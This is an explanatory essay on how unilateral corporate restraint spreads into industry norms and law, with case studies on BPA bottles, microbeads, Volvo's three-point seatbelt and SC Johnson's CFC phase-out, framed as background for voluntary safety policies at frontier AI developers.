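# When one firm's self-restraint became an industry or legal standard: the historical cases and frontier AI

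## What it means for one firm's restraint to become a standard

Unilateral restraint is a firm's decision to give up a profitable product, practice or exclusive right before any law or agreement requires it. For example, a manufacturer might withdraw an ingredient that scientists have begun to suspect is harmful, or an inventor might let competitors use a patent without charge. Sometimes the firm's rivals later do the same, and occasionally the state makes the conduct compulsory for everyone. In other cases, the rivals take the firm's customers and continue as before.

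People now ask which of these outcomes to expect in artificial intelligence (AI), because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published voluntary safety policies, and some hope competitors and legislators will adopt similar rules. If rivals instead supply what a cautious developer withholds, that developer may lose business without making the public safer.

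### Restraint, industry standard and codification

The first mover is the firm that restrains itself before its rivals do. An industry standard is a practice that most firms in a market follow, whether or not a law requires it. Codification means turning a practice that firms already follow into a law, regulation or treaty. A standard can last for decades without codification, and a legislature can impose a rule that no firm has tried.

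American baby bottles went through both stages, one after the other. Manufacturers used to make many of them from polycarbonate, a plastic made with the chemical bisphenol A (BPA), but stopped after a public outcry. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which plastics may touch food in the United States, changed its regulations only afterward. The FDA's *Indirect Food Additives* (2012), a final rule of 17 July, withdrew permission for polycarbonate in baby bottles and spill-proof training cups solely because manufacturers had already abandoned those uses. The agency set aside every comment about BPA's safety as irrelevant to whether they had done so. Its evidence included a poll of resin producers with over 97% of the world's capacity, who reported that to their knowledge they no longer sold the material for bottles or cups bound for the American market.

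This is a nearly pure case of codification, and the law went only as far as the industry already had. Commenters asked the FDA to cover pacifiers, teethers and breast pumps as well, but the agency declined because the petition did not mention those products and nobody had shown that manufacturers had stopped using the plastic in them. The change did bar newcomers from bringing the old material back, since American law treats food that contains an unapproved additive as adulterated.

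A firm can change its industry without restraining itself, as when it invents a better razor and competitors copy it because it sells. A firm that restrains itself earns less, at least for some time, than it would have earned by carrying on. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) describes firms choosing between a "bad" technology that does harm and a "good" one that costs more. Any firm that looks only at today's market picks the bad one, so a firm that picks the good one needs a later gain or a motive other than profit.

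Restraint can be hard to distinguish from ordinary product development. In the 1980s the oil company Arco developed a cleaner gasoline called EC-X. Adding a cleaner fuel to the range is ordinary product development, but withdrawing the dirtier fuel would be restraint. And if drivers will pay enough extra for the cleaner fuel, the firm sacrifices nothing and its decision is easy to explain.

### How one firm's move reaches the others

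A firm's decision to restrain itself does not bind other firms, so it becomes a standard only if it spreads to competitors. It can spread in five main ways, and a single case often involves several.

Customers may come to expect the new conduct. Healio (2012), a medical news publisher, reported that the makers of baby bottles said they had dropped BPA "in response to consumer preference". For this to work, customers must be able to tell the restrained firm's product from the others, and often they cannot. One commenter on the FDA's rule complained that without labels the public could not check the industry's claim. Shoppers had the same problem with microbeads, tiny plastic spheres that cosmetics makers added to face scrubs and toothpaste from the mid-1990s as a cheap abrasive, and which pass through sewage works into lakes and seas. *The Microbead-Free Waters Act of 2015*, by the legal scholar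 Strifling (2016), describes an app from the campaign Beat the Microbead that let shoppers scan a bar code to see whether a product contained them.

One firm's restraint may become a standard because large buyers demand it. Denicolò doubts that consumer concern can explain much where the harm lies in a production process or in an intermediate good, which firms sell to other firms, because the public never sees either. But a supermarket chain or a food processor can write a condition into its contracts and send inspectors, and a supplier that sells much of its output to that buyer has to comply or find other customers. Buyers used this leverage over tuna, timber and fish from 1990 onwards.

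The first mover may prove that a substitute works. Industries usually oppose a new rule by arguing that it would cost too much, and officials rarely know the true cost. A firm that already makes the cleaner product does much to settle the argument. Denicolò's model depends on officials not knowing the cost. A firm's claim that compliance is cheap is not credible, because a firm that stands to gain from the rule would make it whether or not it were true. Adopting the expensive technology before the law requires it is much harder to fake.

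Regulators may copy the practice, as the FDA did with bottles. Arco's gasoline is a more ambitious case because one firm's practice became the model for a rule on an unwilling industry. In 1992, California's Air Resources Board adopted new gasoline regulations that were widely expected to raise refining costs substantially. The refiners' trade association fought them, but Arco, the largest firm, supported them and asked the board to base the state's 1996 standards on its EC-X gasoline. Denicolò takes these facts from a case study by the economist J. Brown, who also found that the industry became more concentrated after the rules tightened.

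Arco is therefore also an example of the remaining route, in which a firm lobbies for its own practice to become law. A company that has already paid for a change naturally has an interest in seeing its competitors pay too. Johnson & Johnson, one of the companies that had promised to phase out microbeads, asked a Colorado legislator to propose a ban. Strifling suggests the company may have worried that competitors would keep using the cheap beads while more responsible firms phased them out. Economists call a more aggressive version of this motive raising rivals' costs, which means gaining an advantage by making competitors' costs rise more than one's own.

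Sometimes an industry wants a law mainly so that one rule applies everywhere. By late 2015 nine American states had banned microbeads on differing terms, as had several New York counties. Industry representatives objected to this "patchwork" and backed a single federal ban, which Congress passed that December without a recorded vote against it in either house. The American Chemistry Council's *FDA Acts on ACC Petition, Changes Rule Regulating BPA in Baby Bottles* gives a similar reason for the trade association's request to the FDA. The association's spokesman still said that BPA was safe in contact with food, but he called confusion over baby bottles an "unnecessary distraction" for consumers, legislators and state regulators.

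Visible restraint can also backfire on the firm. *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* models a company that could comply with a future rule cheaply and must decide how much to do in advance. Doing a lot makes a new rule less likely, but it also reveals that the company's costs are low. If the rule comes anyway, officials may enforce it more strictly against that company than against others. Such a firm may prefer to avoid standing out, so an absence of first movers does not show that restraint would be expensive.

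### Competitive replacement

All of these routes take time, and in the meantime competitors can sell to the customers the first mover has turned away. This is called competitive replacement, and when it happens, total harm falls little or not at all.

Suppose an industry sells 100 units a year of a harmful product and one firm sells 25 of them. The firm stops. If nobody fills the gap, sales fall to 75. If rivals fill 80% of it, they sell 20 more units, and the total is 95. The first mover has given up a quarter of the market and the harm has fallen by 5%. In general, if *s* is the firm's share of sales and *r* is the fraction of the gap that rivals fill,

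fall in total sales = *s* × (1 − *r*) = 0.25 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.05.

The rivals, meanwhile, have gone from 75 units to 95, a gain of more than a quarter, at the first mover's expense.

The formula treats all units as equally harmful, which they may not be. If each of the 20 replacement units did 25% more damage than a unit it replaced, together they would do as much harm as the original 25. If they were any more harmful, the public would be worse off than before. But replacement gets harder as more firms follow. If rivals with another 50 units stopped as well, the one remaining seller, with 25, would have to quadruple its output to restore the old total.

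Most of the dispute in real cases is about *r*, and courts have taken opposite views of it. In November 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal refused to order the oil company Shell to cut its scope 3 emissions, chiefly those from customers burning its fuel, by 45%. According to a summary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the court reasoned that Shell could comply by selling less oil and gas, and that competitors would then take its place with no reduction in emissions. The court also found the "signalling effect" of such an order on other companies too speculative to count. In effect, it assumed that *r* was 1 and that no other company would follow.

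An American court had rejected that assumption seven years earlier. The Bureau of Land Management, which leases federal land for mining, had approved four coal leases in Wyoming. According to the case summary in Justia's *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), it reasoned that refusing them would not have lowered national carbon dioxide emissions, since other coal would replace whatever stayed in the ground. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed. E&E News' *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal* quotes the judges calling perfect substitution "irrational" and contrary to basic principles of supply and demand. If a large source of coal disappears, the remaining sellers have to dig more expensive coal, the price rises and some buyers use less or switch to something else. That puts *r* below 1, though it does not establish how far below.

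The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Lexxion's *Climate Litigation Brief #4/2024* (2024) describes the Dutch court's concern as the buying and reselling of oil and gas, where another trader can supply the same fuel. The American case was about coal that somebody would have to mine. Replacement is easiest where the restrained firm was only a middleman, or where rivals have spare capacity and an identical product, and hardest where the firm controlled something scarce. A plausible estimate of *r* therefore has to start from what the firm did in its market.

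### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to each historical case:

1. Was the move early and costly?
2. Did rivals follow?
3. Did the law copy it?
4. What would have happened anyway?

According to Beat the Microbead's *Global Impact*, Unilever was among the campaign's first successes, promising to phase microbeads out of its whole range, and L'Oréal, Colgate-Palmolive, Beiersdorf, Procter & Gamble and Johnson & Johnson made the same promise in 2013. Illinois became the first of nine states to ban the beads in June 2014, after the companies had made their promises. How much the promises cost them is less certain. The beads were cheap and the industry liked them, but an abrasive is easy to replace, and the companies promised a phase-out rather than immediate withdrawal.

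Rivals followed within about a year, at least on paper. The federal Act banned manufacture from July 2017 and sale across state lines from July 2018. Like California's statute, it made no exception for "biodegradable" plastics, which most of the state bans had allowed, and some commentators thought Congress had modeled it on California's. If so, Congress put into law a rule that companies broadly accepted, but took the terms from a state legislature rather than from any company's pledge.

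It is much harder to say whether any of this depended on Unilever. The campaign was pressing all the big brands at once, and the United Nations Environment Programme credited it, not any company, with persuading the multinationals. Dauvergne (2018), in *The power of environmental norms*, argues that norms like this one spread faster when evidence of harm is getting stronger, activism is growing and corporate resistance is weak. Those conditions would have pushed L'Oréal and Procter & Gamble whatever Unilever did. If Unilever had kept quiet, another company would quite possibly have gone first a few months later.

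Nobody can observe what would have happened had the firm not moved, so it is hard to show that its restraint led to the standard. A common cause, such as a campaign, may have produced both. A firm may also act early because it expects a law, in which case the law caused the restraint. Denicolò cites research on two American statutes, an appliance-efficiency act of 1987 and the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, in which companies exceeded the existing standards before Congress tightened them. The researchers could not tell whether the firms wanted to influence the new standards or were, in their words, "purely anticipatory". Companies also sometimes restrain themselves to prevent or weaken a coming law, which is called pre-emptive self-regulation, and the right comparison may then be with a stricter rule that was never adopted. Survivorship bias is a further problem, since people mostly remember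 the cases in which rivals followed.

Between 2014 and 2019 Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Costco each adopted a company-wide minimum wage that no law required. Amazon's, of $15 an hour, took effect in November 2018. *Spillover Effects from Voluntary Employer Minimum Wages* (Derenoncourt, Noelke and colleagues, 2021) examines whether other employers followed. It draws on millions of online job advertisements, exact dates and many local labour markets, far more evidence than any historian of a single industry has. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *The Effects of Major Retailers Raising Their Minimum Wages*, reports that where Amazon's average wage rose by 10%, advertised wages at other firms in the same labour market rose by 2.3%. The most common response was to match the big retailer's minimum wage.

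The researchers then found a fault in their method and said so in a notice on the paper. The effect came from mean reversion, the tendency of an unusually low or high reading to be followed by a more ordinary one. An employer whose advertised wage happens to be low one month will probably advertise a higher one later, whether or not Amazon has announced anything. The evidence of spillovers disappeared with corrected estimators and placebo tests, which apply a method where there should be no effect. The later study, *Voluntary Minimum Wages* (2025), uses payroll records and finds that the retailers raised pay substantially for their own workers, in more than 3 million jobs. Its estimates of the effect on other employers are "small, often economically negligible".

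## Volvo and the three-point seatbelt, 1959–1984

Volvo's three-point seatbelt is the usual example of a company whose generosity changed its industry. In 1959 the Swedish carmaker began fitting a belt that crosses both the chest and the lap as standard equipment in the front seats of its cars. By its own account, it also let every competitor use the patent without charge. Most cars now have such a belt, and many countries require people to wear it. Volvo's gift doesn't account for everything that came later. Other engineers had already done much of the design work, nobody has established when Volvo made the gift, and most American drivers didn't wear the belt for years after the law required one in their cars.

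### Where the buckle goes

Sweden's first widely used car seatbelt came from a power company. Road accidents among staff of the Swedish State Power Board, now Vattenfall, were rising in the early 1950s, so it asked its vehicle suppliers for belts. According to Vattenfall, the manufacturers replied that a belt would make motorists think driving was dangerous. Two Vattenfall engineers, Bengt Odelgard and Per-Olof Weman, then tested their own ideas by dropping cars with dummies inside from a crane. They settled on a single strap running from above the shoulder to a low point on the other side of the body. Volvo sold this two-point diagonal belt as an accessory and made it standard on its sports models in 1958.

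A diagonal strap holds the chest but leaves the hips free, so in a crash the wearer can slide forward underneath it (submarining) or be thrown out if the door opens. Volvo's accident investigators saw both happen in real crashes, according to Bohlin's *Refinements of Restraint System Design* (1981). Nils Bohlin joined Volvo in 1958 from the aircraft maker Saab, where he had designed ejection seats, and Volvo's president, Gunnar Engellau, asked him for a better belt. Engellau also had a personal reason, since a relative of his had died in a road accident partly because of the shortcomings of a two-point belt, according to Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo*.

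The obvious remedy was to add a lap strap, which two Americans, Roger Griswold and Hugh De Haven, had done in a 1951 design. Their belt "left the buckle in the middle", according to the NZ Herald. The chest and lap straps met at a buckle on the wearer's abdomen, and another piece of webbing tied the buckle to an anchor beside the seat, so the three pieces formed a Y. When a crash throws the wearer forward, the chest strap pulls the buckle upward, dragging the lap strap off the pelvis and into the belly. The soft organs there cannot take the load that the pelvis can.

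Bohlin removed the stem of the earlier Y-shaped belt. In his layout, both straps meet in a V at a buckle fixed beside the hip, close to the floor, so the buckle cannot ride up and the lap strap stays on the pelvis. *Safety belt*, his American patent, describes one continuous strap that starts at a mounting behind the shoulder, crosses the chest, slips through a hoop at the buckle and returns across the hips to the floor on the same side. The wearer can fasten it with one hand. Bohlin also attached all three points to the car's body or floor. Earlier belts passed much of the load to the backrest, which could bend forward or tear the seat loose even at low speeds, and they pressed down on the spine.

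By 1981 Bohlin estimated that Volvo had investigated some 50,000 accidents, about half of them with belts in use, and had found almost no abdominal injuries from its own belt, all of them minor. He blamed the Y-type belt entirely for the alarming abdominal injuries that other researchers were reporting. He was judging his own invention from his employer's files, but the mechanical argument is simple and easy to check on a test sled, and Swedish officials accepted it.

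Volvo's three-point belt was not wholly new. Swedish patent examiners doubted that it was original enough to protect because another three-point belt already existed, according to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*. The American patent lists Griswold's among the earlier designs. Vattenfall claims that Volvo's belt was based on Vattenfall's research, and Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* describes a prototype presented to Volvo in the 1950s, which Bohlin then perfected. *The Seat Belt* (Andreasson and Baeckstroem, 2000), a history of Vattenfall's project, connects the power company itself with the step from two points to three, before it left the work to industry in 1959.

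Volvo's patent was therefore fairly narrow. It covered a particular way of anchoring a belt, which several people had nearly arrived at. A competitor could probably have avoided the patent and still sold a three-point belt, though a worse one.

### The story of the free patent

Volvo applied for a Swedish patent on the three-point belt on 29 August 1958 and received an American one on 10 July 1962. Modern accounts agree that the company let others use the design, but they disagree about when. Volvo Cars states that it made the patent available to all carmakers "immediately", and its *Volvo's three-point safety belt turns 50* calls it an "open patent", free to anyone who wanted it. *Nils Bohlin*, a profile from Lemelson-MIT, an American programme that honours inventors, places the decision around 1963, when every Volvo leaving the factory had the belt.

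Social media posts attribute to Volvo the best-known statement of its motive, that the patent "had more value as a free life-saving tool than something to profit from". Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking website, traced the wording to a 2013 article by a British car dealer, whose staff were describing the decision in their own words. The article also quoted a Volvo executive who called the release of the patent "visionary". Carsales' *The three-point seatbelt hits major milestone* (2009) had already printed that remark for the belt's fiftieth anniversary.

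None of these accounts cites a document from 1959 to 1963, such as a licence, an announcement or board minutes. Truth or Fiction calls Volvo's gift well documented, but its oldest evidence is a Volvo press release from 2009. Bohlin's long 1981 paper lists Volvo's contributions to belt safety year by year, often proudly, but never mentions that the patent was free. Volvo's *For the Benefit of Mankind* (1999), a press text for the fortieth anniversary, celebrates a German award for the patent but does not mention that Volvo gave it away.

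The lack of a known contemporary record is only weak evidence against the story that Volvo gave the design away, since one may well survive in a company archive. There is also no sign that Volvo charged or sued a competitor. Volvo most likely did allow free use, either by policy or by never enforcing its rights, and the public story of a deliberate gift probably took its present form decades later.

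The cost of the decision to Volvo depends on when it was made. American patents then lasted seventeen years from the grant, so this one would have run until July 1979. In 1959 hardly any customers wanted belts, so the right to charge for the design was worth very little. After 1968, when federal law required belts in every new American car, it could have been worth a great deal. A promise made in 1959 and kept through the 1970s would be a sacrifice, even if it looked cheap at the time. But rivals could use other layouts, which would have limited what Volvo could charge.

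Fitting the belt as standard was a separate decision, with more immediate drawbacks for Volvo. The company had to put the belt in every car, and buyers at first resisted it, according to Volvo Cars' *A million lives saved since Volvo invented the three-point safety belt* (2009). Volvo hired a racing driver, Orvar Aspholm, to roll cars in front of crowds at up to 49 miles an hour and climb out unhurt. Engellau also expected a commercial return because he saw the benefit of a distinct image built on safety, so the belt was partly restraint and partly ordinary product development.

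### From Volvo's cars to the Swedish rules

Swedish rivals were responding to more than Volvo's example. The Swedish authorities issued their first belt regulations in April 1958, more than a year before Volvo's new belt went on sale, and manufacturers could submit belts for official approval. By 1962 the National Road Board estimated that over 60% of Swedish cars had some kind of front belt. *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, by the German patent office (DPMA), puts the share among new cars at more than three quarters in 1961.

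Most of these were Vattenfall's diagonal type. According to Bohlin, the three-point belt was "almost entirely" confined to Volvos. He thought Volvo's decision to fit belts as standard had put pressure on its competitors and helped sales of belts for older cars. That is plausible, but at first the pressure spread seatbelts in general, not his design.

Belt makers adopted the V layout only after trying the alternatives. Klippan, a large Swedish producer that also supplied designs to Saab's car business, applied for a patent on its own Y-type belt in 1957. It sold diagonal belts, turned gradually to the Y-type in the early 1960s, and adopted Volvo's V layout in 1964. Bohlin said the Y-type appealed because it was easier to install and market. Klippan waited five years to use the better design if the patent had been free since 1959, but switched almost at once if Volvo released it around 1963.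 The timing fits the later date somewhat better, though Klippan may just have seen more crash reports by then.

The law followed in July 1966. New Swedish regulations required that the straps keep their position under load, which in practice eliminated the Y-type. They also barred diagonal belts from seats next to a door and told makers to discontinue a harness with two shoulder straps, which tended to pull the lap strap upward. Bohlin called the rules an adoption of "a great deal" of Volvo's thinking from 1959. They applied to the kind of belt a maker could sell for approval. The duty to install belts came a little later, and there too the law trailed Volvo's own practice, according to the dates Bohlin gives:

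| Equipment | Standard in Volvos | Required in Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Three-point belt, front seats | 1959 | 1969 models |
| Belts, rear seats | 1967 | 1970 models |
| Self-locking reel, front seats | 1968 | 1974 models |
| Self-locking reel, rear seats | 1971 | 1975 models |

The reel in the last two rows lets out webbing in normal driving and locks in a crash, so the wearer no longer has to adjust the strap by hand. The first dates are for Scandinavia or a few markets. Volvo extended the front belt to the United States and elsewhere in 1963.

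As with the baby bottles, the law codified existing practice, but here it followed one manufacturer well before the others had converged. Volvo's practice became law quickly because the firm and the officials worked closely together. Bertil Aldman, the doctor who headed the Swedish authority for testing and approving belts, went on a lecture tour of the United States with Bohlin to explain Volvo's belt. Bohlin praised the cooperation and thought it had removed the worst designs from the market. The 1966 rules seem to have imposed little on the leading belt maker, Klippan, because it had already changed its belts, though a competitor might have worried about Volvo's influence on the regulator.

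### The United States

American carmakers had offered belts before Volvo. Nash sold factory-fitted lap belts on its 1949 models but dropped them within a year for lack of interest. In 1955, as part of an initiative by its rising executive Robert McNamara, Ford announced lap belts as an option on some of its 1956 models. Chrysler did the same, and General Motors and American Motors followed somewhat later. Ford's rivals had matched its offer, a first step toward an industry standard, but its safety campaign failed because few buyers chose the belts, and all the initiatives soon faded.

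Volvo made belts standard rather than optional, while they remained rare in American cars. *A Half Century of Attempts to Re-solve Vehicle Occupant Safety* (Waters, Macnabb and Brown, 1998) reports that only 9% of American cars had belts in 1963. Yet among owners who had chosen belts, 47% said they always wore them on local trips, which suggests that the option reached people who were already careful.

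Government regulation then made seatbelts standard, which the market had not done. New York State had ordered lap belts in all cars sold there by 1964. In 1966, after the campaigner Ralph Nader and several senators had pressed for federal rules, Congress created a Department of Transportation with the power to set vehicle standards, and the first of these took effect in 1968. Manufacturers had fought them, arguing that Americans would not wear belts and that belts would spoil the styling and hurt sales. They claimed that a belt cost between $23 and $34, while research by Senators Warren Magnuson and Walter Mondale put the figure at about $3. Sales did not fall, and some buyers came to find safety equipment attractive.

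The carmakers complied, but with belts as unattractive as they had predicted. Thousands of European cars with comfortable three-point belts were already on American roads. American manufacturers instead installed separate lap and shoulder belts, each of which had its own buckle and had to be adjusted by hand, and a driver wearing them often could not reach the dashboard controls. Executives told the press that the straps looked like "spaghetti". Nader accused the firms of engineering the belts for "human irritation". Waters and colleagues agree that resentment of regulation was the motive, but they infer this mainly from press reports, and reluctance to spend money on redesign would have produced much the same belt.

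American firms had access to a better design but, for whatever reason, did not use it. Ford's engineers almost certainly knew about it, because Ford's patent for a safety harness, granted in 1966, cites Bohlin's. If Bohlin's patent was free to use by then, that was not enough to make the American carmakers adopt the belt.

Volvo's crash data had more effect on the American debate. In 1967 Bohlin presented a study of all 28,000 accidents involving a Volvo in Sweden over one year. Because the belt was standard, the company could compare belted and unbelted people in the same make of car on the same roads, with far more cases than a carmaker with optional belts could have collected. Volvo Cars reports that belts reduced injuries by 50–60%, while Lemelson-MIT gives a figure of up to 75%. In his 1981 paper, Bohlin reported a reduction of about 24% for minor and moderate injuries and 68% for severe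 and fatal ones. Such comparisons tend to overstate the belt's effect, since people who buckle up may also drive more carefully.

American manufacturers had been telling the public there was no conclusive evidence for belts, especially shoulder straps. In January 1968 William Haddon, director of the National Highway Safety Bureau, answered with Bohlin's Swedish study, in which nobody wearing lap and shoulder belts had died at speeds under 60 miles an hour. The study probably helped officials defend a rule they had already decided on, though Lemelson-MIT credits it with helping to inspire the American requirement. The press was covering the dispute over shoulder belts by April 1967, before Bohlin presented his results later that year.

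### What compulsory wearing did

A belt in the car does nothing for someone who sits on it. If belts cut severe and fatal injuries by a share *e* and a share *w* of people wear them, then roughly

fall in severe and fatal injuries = *w* × *e*.

If *e* is Bohlin's 68% and *w* is 11%, about the share of American drivers who wore belts in 1979, the fall is about 7%. If *w* is 95%, it is about 65%. The formula probably overstates the benefit, and it assumes that wearers and non-wearers crash equally often and equally hard, but *w* clearly has to be high for the belt to have much effect.

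American regulators first tried to raise belt use with buzzers that sounded when a belt was undone and, for 1974 models, a device that stopped the car from starting until the driver buckled up. Drivers hated the device. Other countries made wearing belts compulsory. The Australian state of Victoria was first, at the turn of 1970–71, and Volvo Cars reports that road deaths there fell by 18% in the first year. That figure covers only one state for one year, and road deaths vary from year to year for many reasons.

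Sweden's belt-wearing law of January 1975 has better figures, but they depend heavily on who calculated them. In recent Volvos, belt use rose from 70% just before the law to 95% that year. The official analysis found that deaths among all car occupants fell by about 12%. Volvo calculated that severe and fatal injuries fell by 45% for drivers and 67% for front passengers. The passenger figure is hard to believe, because even if no front passenger had worn a belt before the law and 95% did afterwards, Bohlin's own estimate of the belt's effect gives a fall of only 65%. Chance or some other change must account for part of the fall.

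Germany provides a clearer test of what makes people comply. From 1974 every new car there had to have seatbelts, and from 1976 the law required people to wear them but set no penalty. About 60% wore them. On 1 August 1984 the government introduced a fine of 40 marks, and the rate rose above 90%.

In the late 1960s, belt use was similar in Canada and the United States. Canadian governments began to make wearing belts compulsory in the mid-1970s, and by the late 1990s around 90% of Canadians wore them, compared with roughly 60% of Americans. The belts themselves cannot explain that gap, because most cars in Canada came from the same American factories.

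Design helped a little. In a 1978 survey of American motorists, nearly 45% of Volvo drivers had their belts on, compared with 18.5% of all motorists in cars that had them. Some of that difference must be due to the kind of person who bought a Volvo.

American laws requiring people to wear seatbelts grew out of a dispute over what carmakers had to install. In 1977 a new transportation secretary, Brock Adams, ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic belts, which close around the occupant without any action. The Reagan administration cancelled the order, insurers and consumer groups sued, and the courts sided with them. In 1984 Reagan's transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, issued a compromise that would phase in airbags or automatic belts from September 1987 to September 1989, unless states containing two thirds of the population had by then passed wearing laws. Carmakers who had disparaged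 belts for twenty years became leading advocates of them, because enough state wearing laws would free them from the requirement. States passed the first of these laws that same year.

### What the patent, the crash data and the laws each achieved

The patent's contribution looks small. Rivals could build other three-point belts, hardly any of them used Volvo's layout in the first years it was supposedly free, and American firms did not adopt it in 1968. Free access may have mattered more when Sweden wrote its 1966 rules, which excluded most other designs. Officials would surely have hesitated to require a layout for which Volvo could charge Saab a fee, though this is a guess, as no record of their reasoning has surfaced.

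Volvo's crash data showed the engineers that the diagonal belt was failing, supported the case against the Y-type, and gave American and Australian officials evidence that did not come from their own reluctant manufacturers. Volvo had these data because it had put the three-point belt in every car, so fitting the belt before customers wanted it was both the costly part of its move and the most influential.

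If Volvo had not acted, Swedes would still have had seatbelts. Vattenfall's belt was already on sale, the state was already testing belts, and Klippan had its own three-point design. But Swedes would probably have worn worse belts for some years longer, and nobody has estimated how many more abdominal injuries this would have caused. Outside Sweden, the largest safety gains came from laws requiring people to wear seatbelts. No carmaker could have imposed these laws by example, and American carmakers supported them only when the alternative was airbags.

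## SC Johnson and the end of CFC aerosols in America, 1974–1978

On 17 June 1975 SC Johnson, an American maker of household products also known as Johnson Wax, announced that it had taken chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) out of its aerosol sprays. Chemists had suggested only a year earlier that these gases might destroy the ozone layer, and no federal law restricted them. Other large companies followed, and in March 1978 the federal government banned CFCs as the propellant in nearly all sprays. Moving early took some courage, but campaigners had already petitioned for a ban, sales of sprays were falling, and a government task force was about to recommend restrictions. SC Johnson probably brought the end of CFC sprays forward by only months.

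### How a spray can could thin the ozone layer

CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers sold them mainly as refrigerants and as propellants, which push the contents out of a spray can. Part of the propellant is liquid and part is gas, and the gas presses on the contents. As the can empties, some of the liquid boils and fills the space, so the pressure stays nearly constant. Of the two common types, CFC-11 boils at about 24°C and CFC-12 at about −30°C, and manufacturers blended them to get the pressure they wanted. Resources' *Aerosol Sprays Timing the Phaseout* lists their other merits: they produce a very fine spray, do not burn, leave no smell or stain, and are among the least toxic chemicals known.

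They also hardly react with anything, which is why they last so long in the air. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what would eventually happen to them:

1. Nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs. Rain does not wash them out, and they can survive for 40 to 150 years.
2. They drift slowly up to the stratosphere. At 20 to 40 kilometres, ultraviolet light is strong enough to split them, and each molecule releases a chlorine atom.
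3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone, which consists of three oxygen atoms: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.
5. The chlorine atom is free again and attacks another ozone molecule. This goes on until it picks up hydrogen, usually from methane, and becomes hydrogen chloride, which is much less reactive.

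One chlorine atom can destroy about a thousand ozone molecules, according to Physics Today (1975), or about 10,000, according to Resources. Ozone absorbs the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In June 1975, the Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere (1975), with members from about a dozen federal agencies, estimated that each 1% of ozone lost would cause 2,100 to 15,000 more cases a year of the common, rarely fatal skin cancers among light-skinned Americans. Americans already had about 300,000 such cases a year.

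Nobody could check the hypothesis by measuring ozone. The task force thought past releases had probably removed 0.5–1% of it, while natural swings were far larger. Only a fall of 5–10% lasting several years would have shown up clearly. By then it would have been late to act, because ozone would go on declining for about a decade after all releases stopped and might need a century to recover. The industry replied that a short wait would do very little harm. In a status report from the period, reproduced in Perfumer & Flavorist (2016), a DuPont scientist calculated that delaying a decision until 1978 would lead to the loss of at most an extra 0.5% of the ozone.

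### What SC Johnson gave up

Sam Johnson, the chief executive, said the change was "effective today". According to SC Johnson's *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*, he took out full-page newspaper advertisements to explain it and promised to label the cans as free of CFCs. He did not present the science as settled, and his own scientists had told him only that the hypothesis "may be possible".

The cost of the decision depends on what share of the company's sprays still contained CFCs in 1975. Neither SC Johnson's accounts nor *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), an independent history mainly about DuPont, gives that share. It was probably small in the United States. The task force found that most household sprays already used other propellants, and that more than 90% of the CFCs in aerosols went into personal products such as hair sprays and deodorants. SC Johnson was the country's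 fifth-largest maker of aerosols, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, but it sold mostly household goods and had introduced water-based aerosols in 1955.

The company replaced CFCs with propane and isobutane, two of the cheapest gases, and says the switch ultimately saved it millions of dollars. This is plausible, since the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household goods, reported in 1977 that sprays without CFCs typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less. Some other firms had not switched because propane and isobutane burn easily. The danger is greater in a hair spray, which contains alcohol, than in a water-based furniture polish, so the change was easier for SC Johnson than for most makers of personal products. SC Johnson claimed to have converted its production lines by the day of the announcement, in which case it must already have known that the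 substitutes worked, but Maxwell and Briscoe describe the announcement as an intention to phase CFCs out.

The sacrifice was clearer abroad. SC Johnson reports that it left the aerosol business in several countries where it had no alternative propellant, and that it abandoned its British antiperspirants although it led that market. In a press release, SC Johnson (2007) adds that some countries "mandated" CFCs, which would have made a substitute illegal there. These withdrawals are the strongest evidence that the company lost business because of its decision, but the company is the only source for them. They probably did little for the ozone layer, because British rivals could go on selling CFC antiperspirants to its former customers. In the United States, the company sold the same products with a different gas, so it left no gap in the market for rivals to fill.

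SC Johnson says other executives called its chief executive reckless, and that one stood up at a meeting and shouted that the chief executive would "ruin" the industry. This story also comes only from the company, but it fits what the rest of the industry was doing. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat, but it was also lobbying for a delay of two or three years.

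Family ownership probably made the decision easier. Sam Johnson was the fourth generation of his family to run the firm, and he had no outside shareholders to persuade that leaving the British market was worthwhile. SC Johnson also had much less to lose than DuPont, because it bought CFCs as an ingredient and could buy something else, while DuPont made and sold them.

### The pressures already at work

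In November 1974 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned the CPSC to ban CFC sprays immediately (Environmental Law Reporter, *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges*, 1975). After years of rapid growth, American purchases of aerosol cans of all kinds fell 5–10% in 1974, from about 3 billion in 1973. The task force could not tell how much of the drop came from worry about aerosols and how much from the recession.

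Politicians in about a dozen states had introduced bills. In June 1975, the same month as SC Johnson's announcement, Oregon became the first state to ban CFC sprays. New York passed a law requiring labels. The federal task force's report, also published that June, concluded that restrictions would be necessary unless new evidence removed the concern, and that they could take effect by January 1978 if the National Academy of Sciences, which was already studying the question, agreed. The task force had finished gathering its information by 15 May, a month before SC Johnson's announcement, so the company cannot have prompted that conclusion. SC Johnson may well have seen restrictions coming. Its own account does not mention the task force, Oregon or the fall in sales, and attributes the decision to Sam Johnson's reading of the science.

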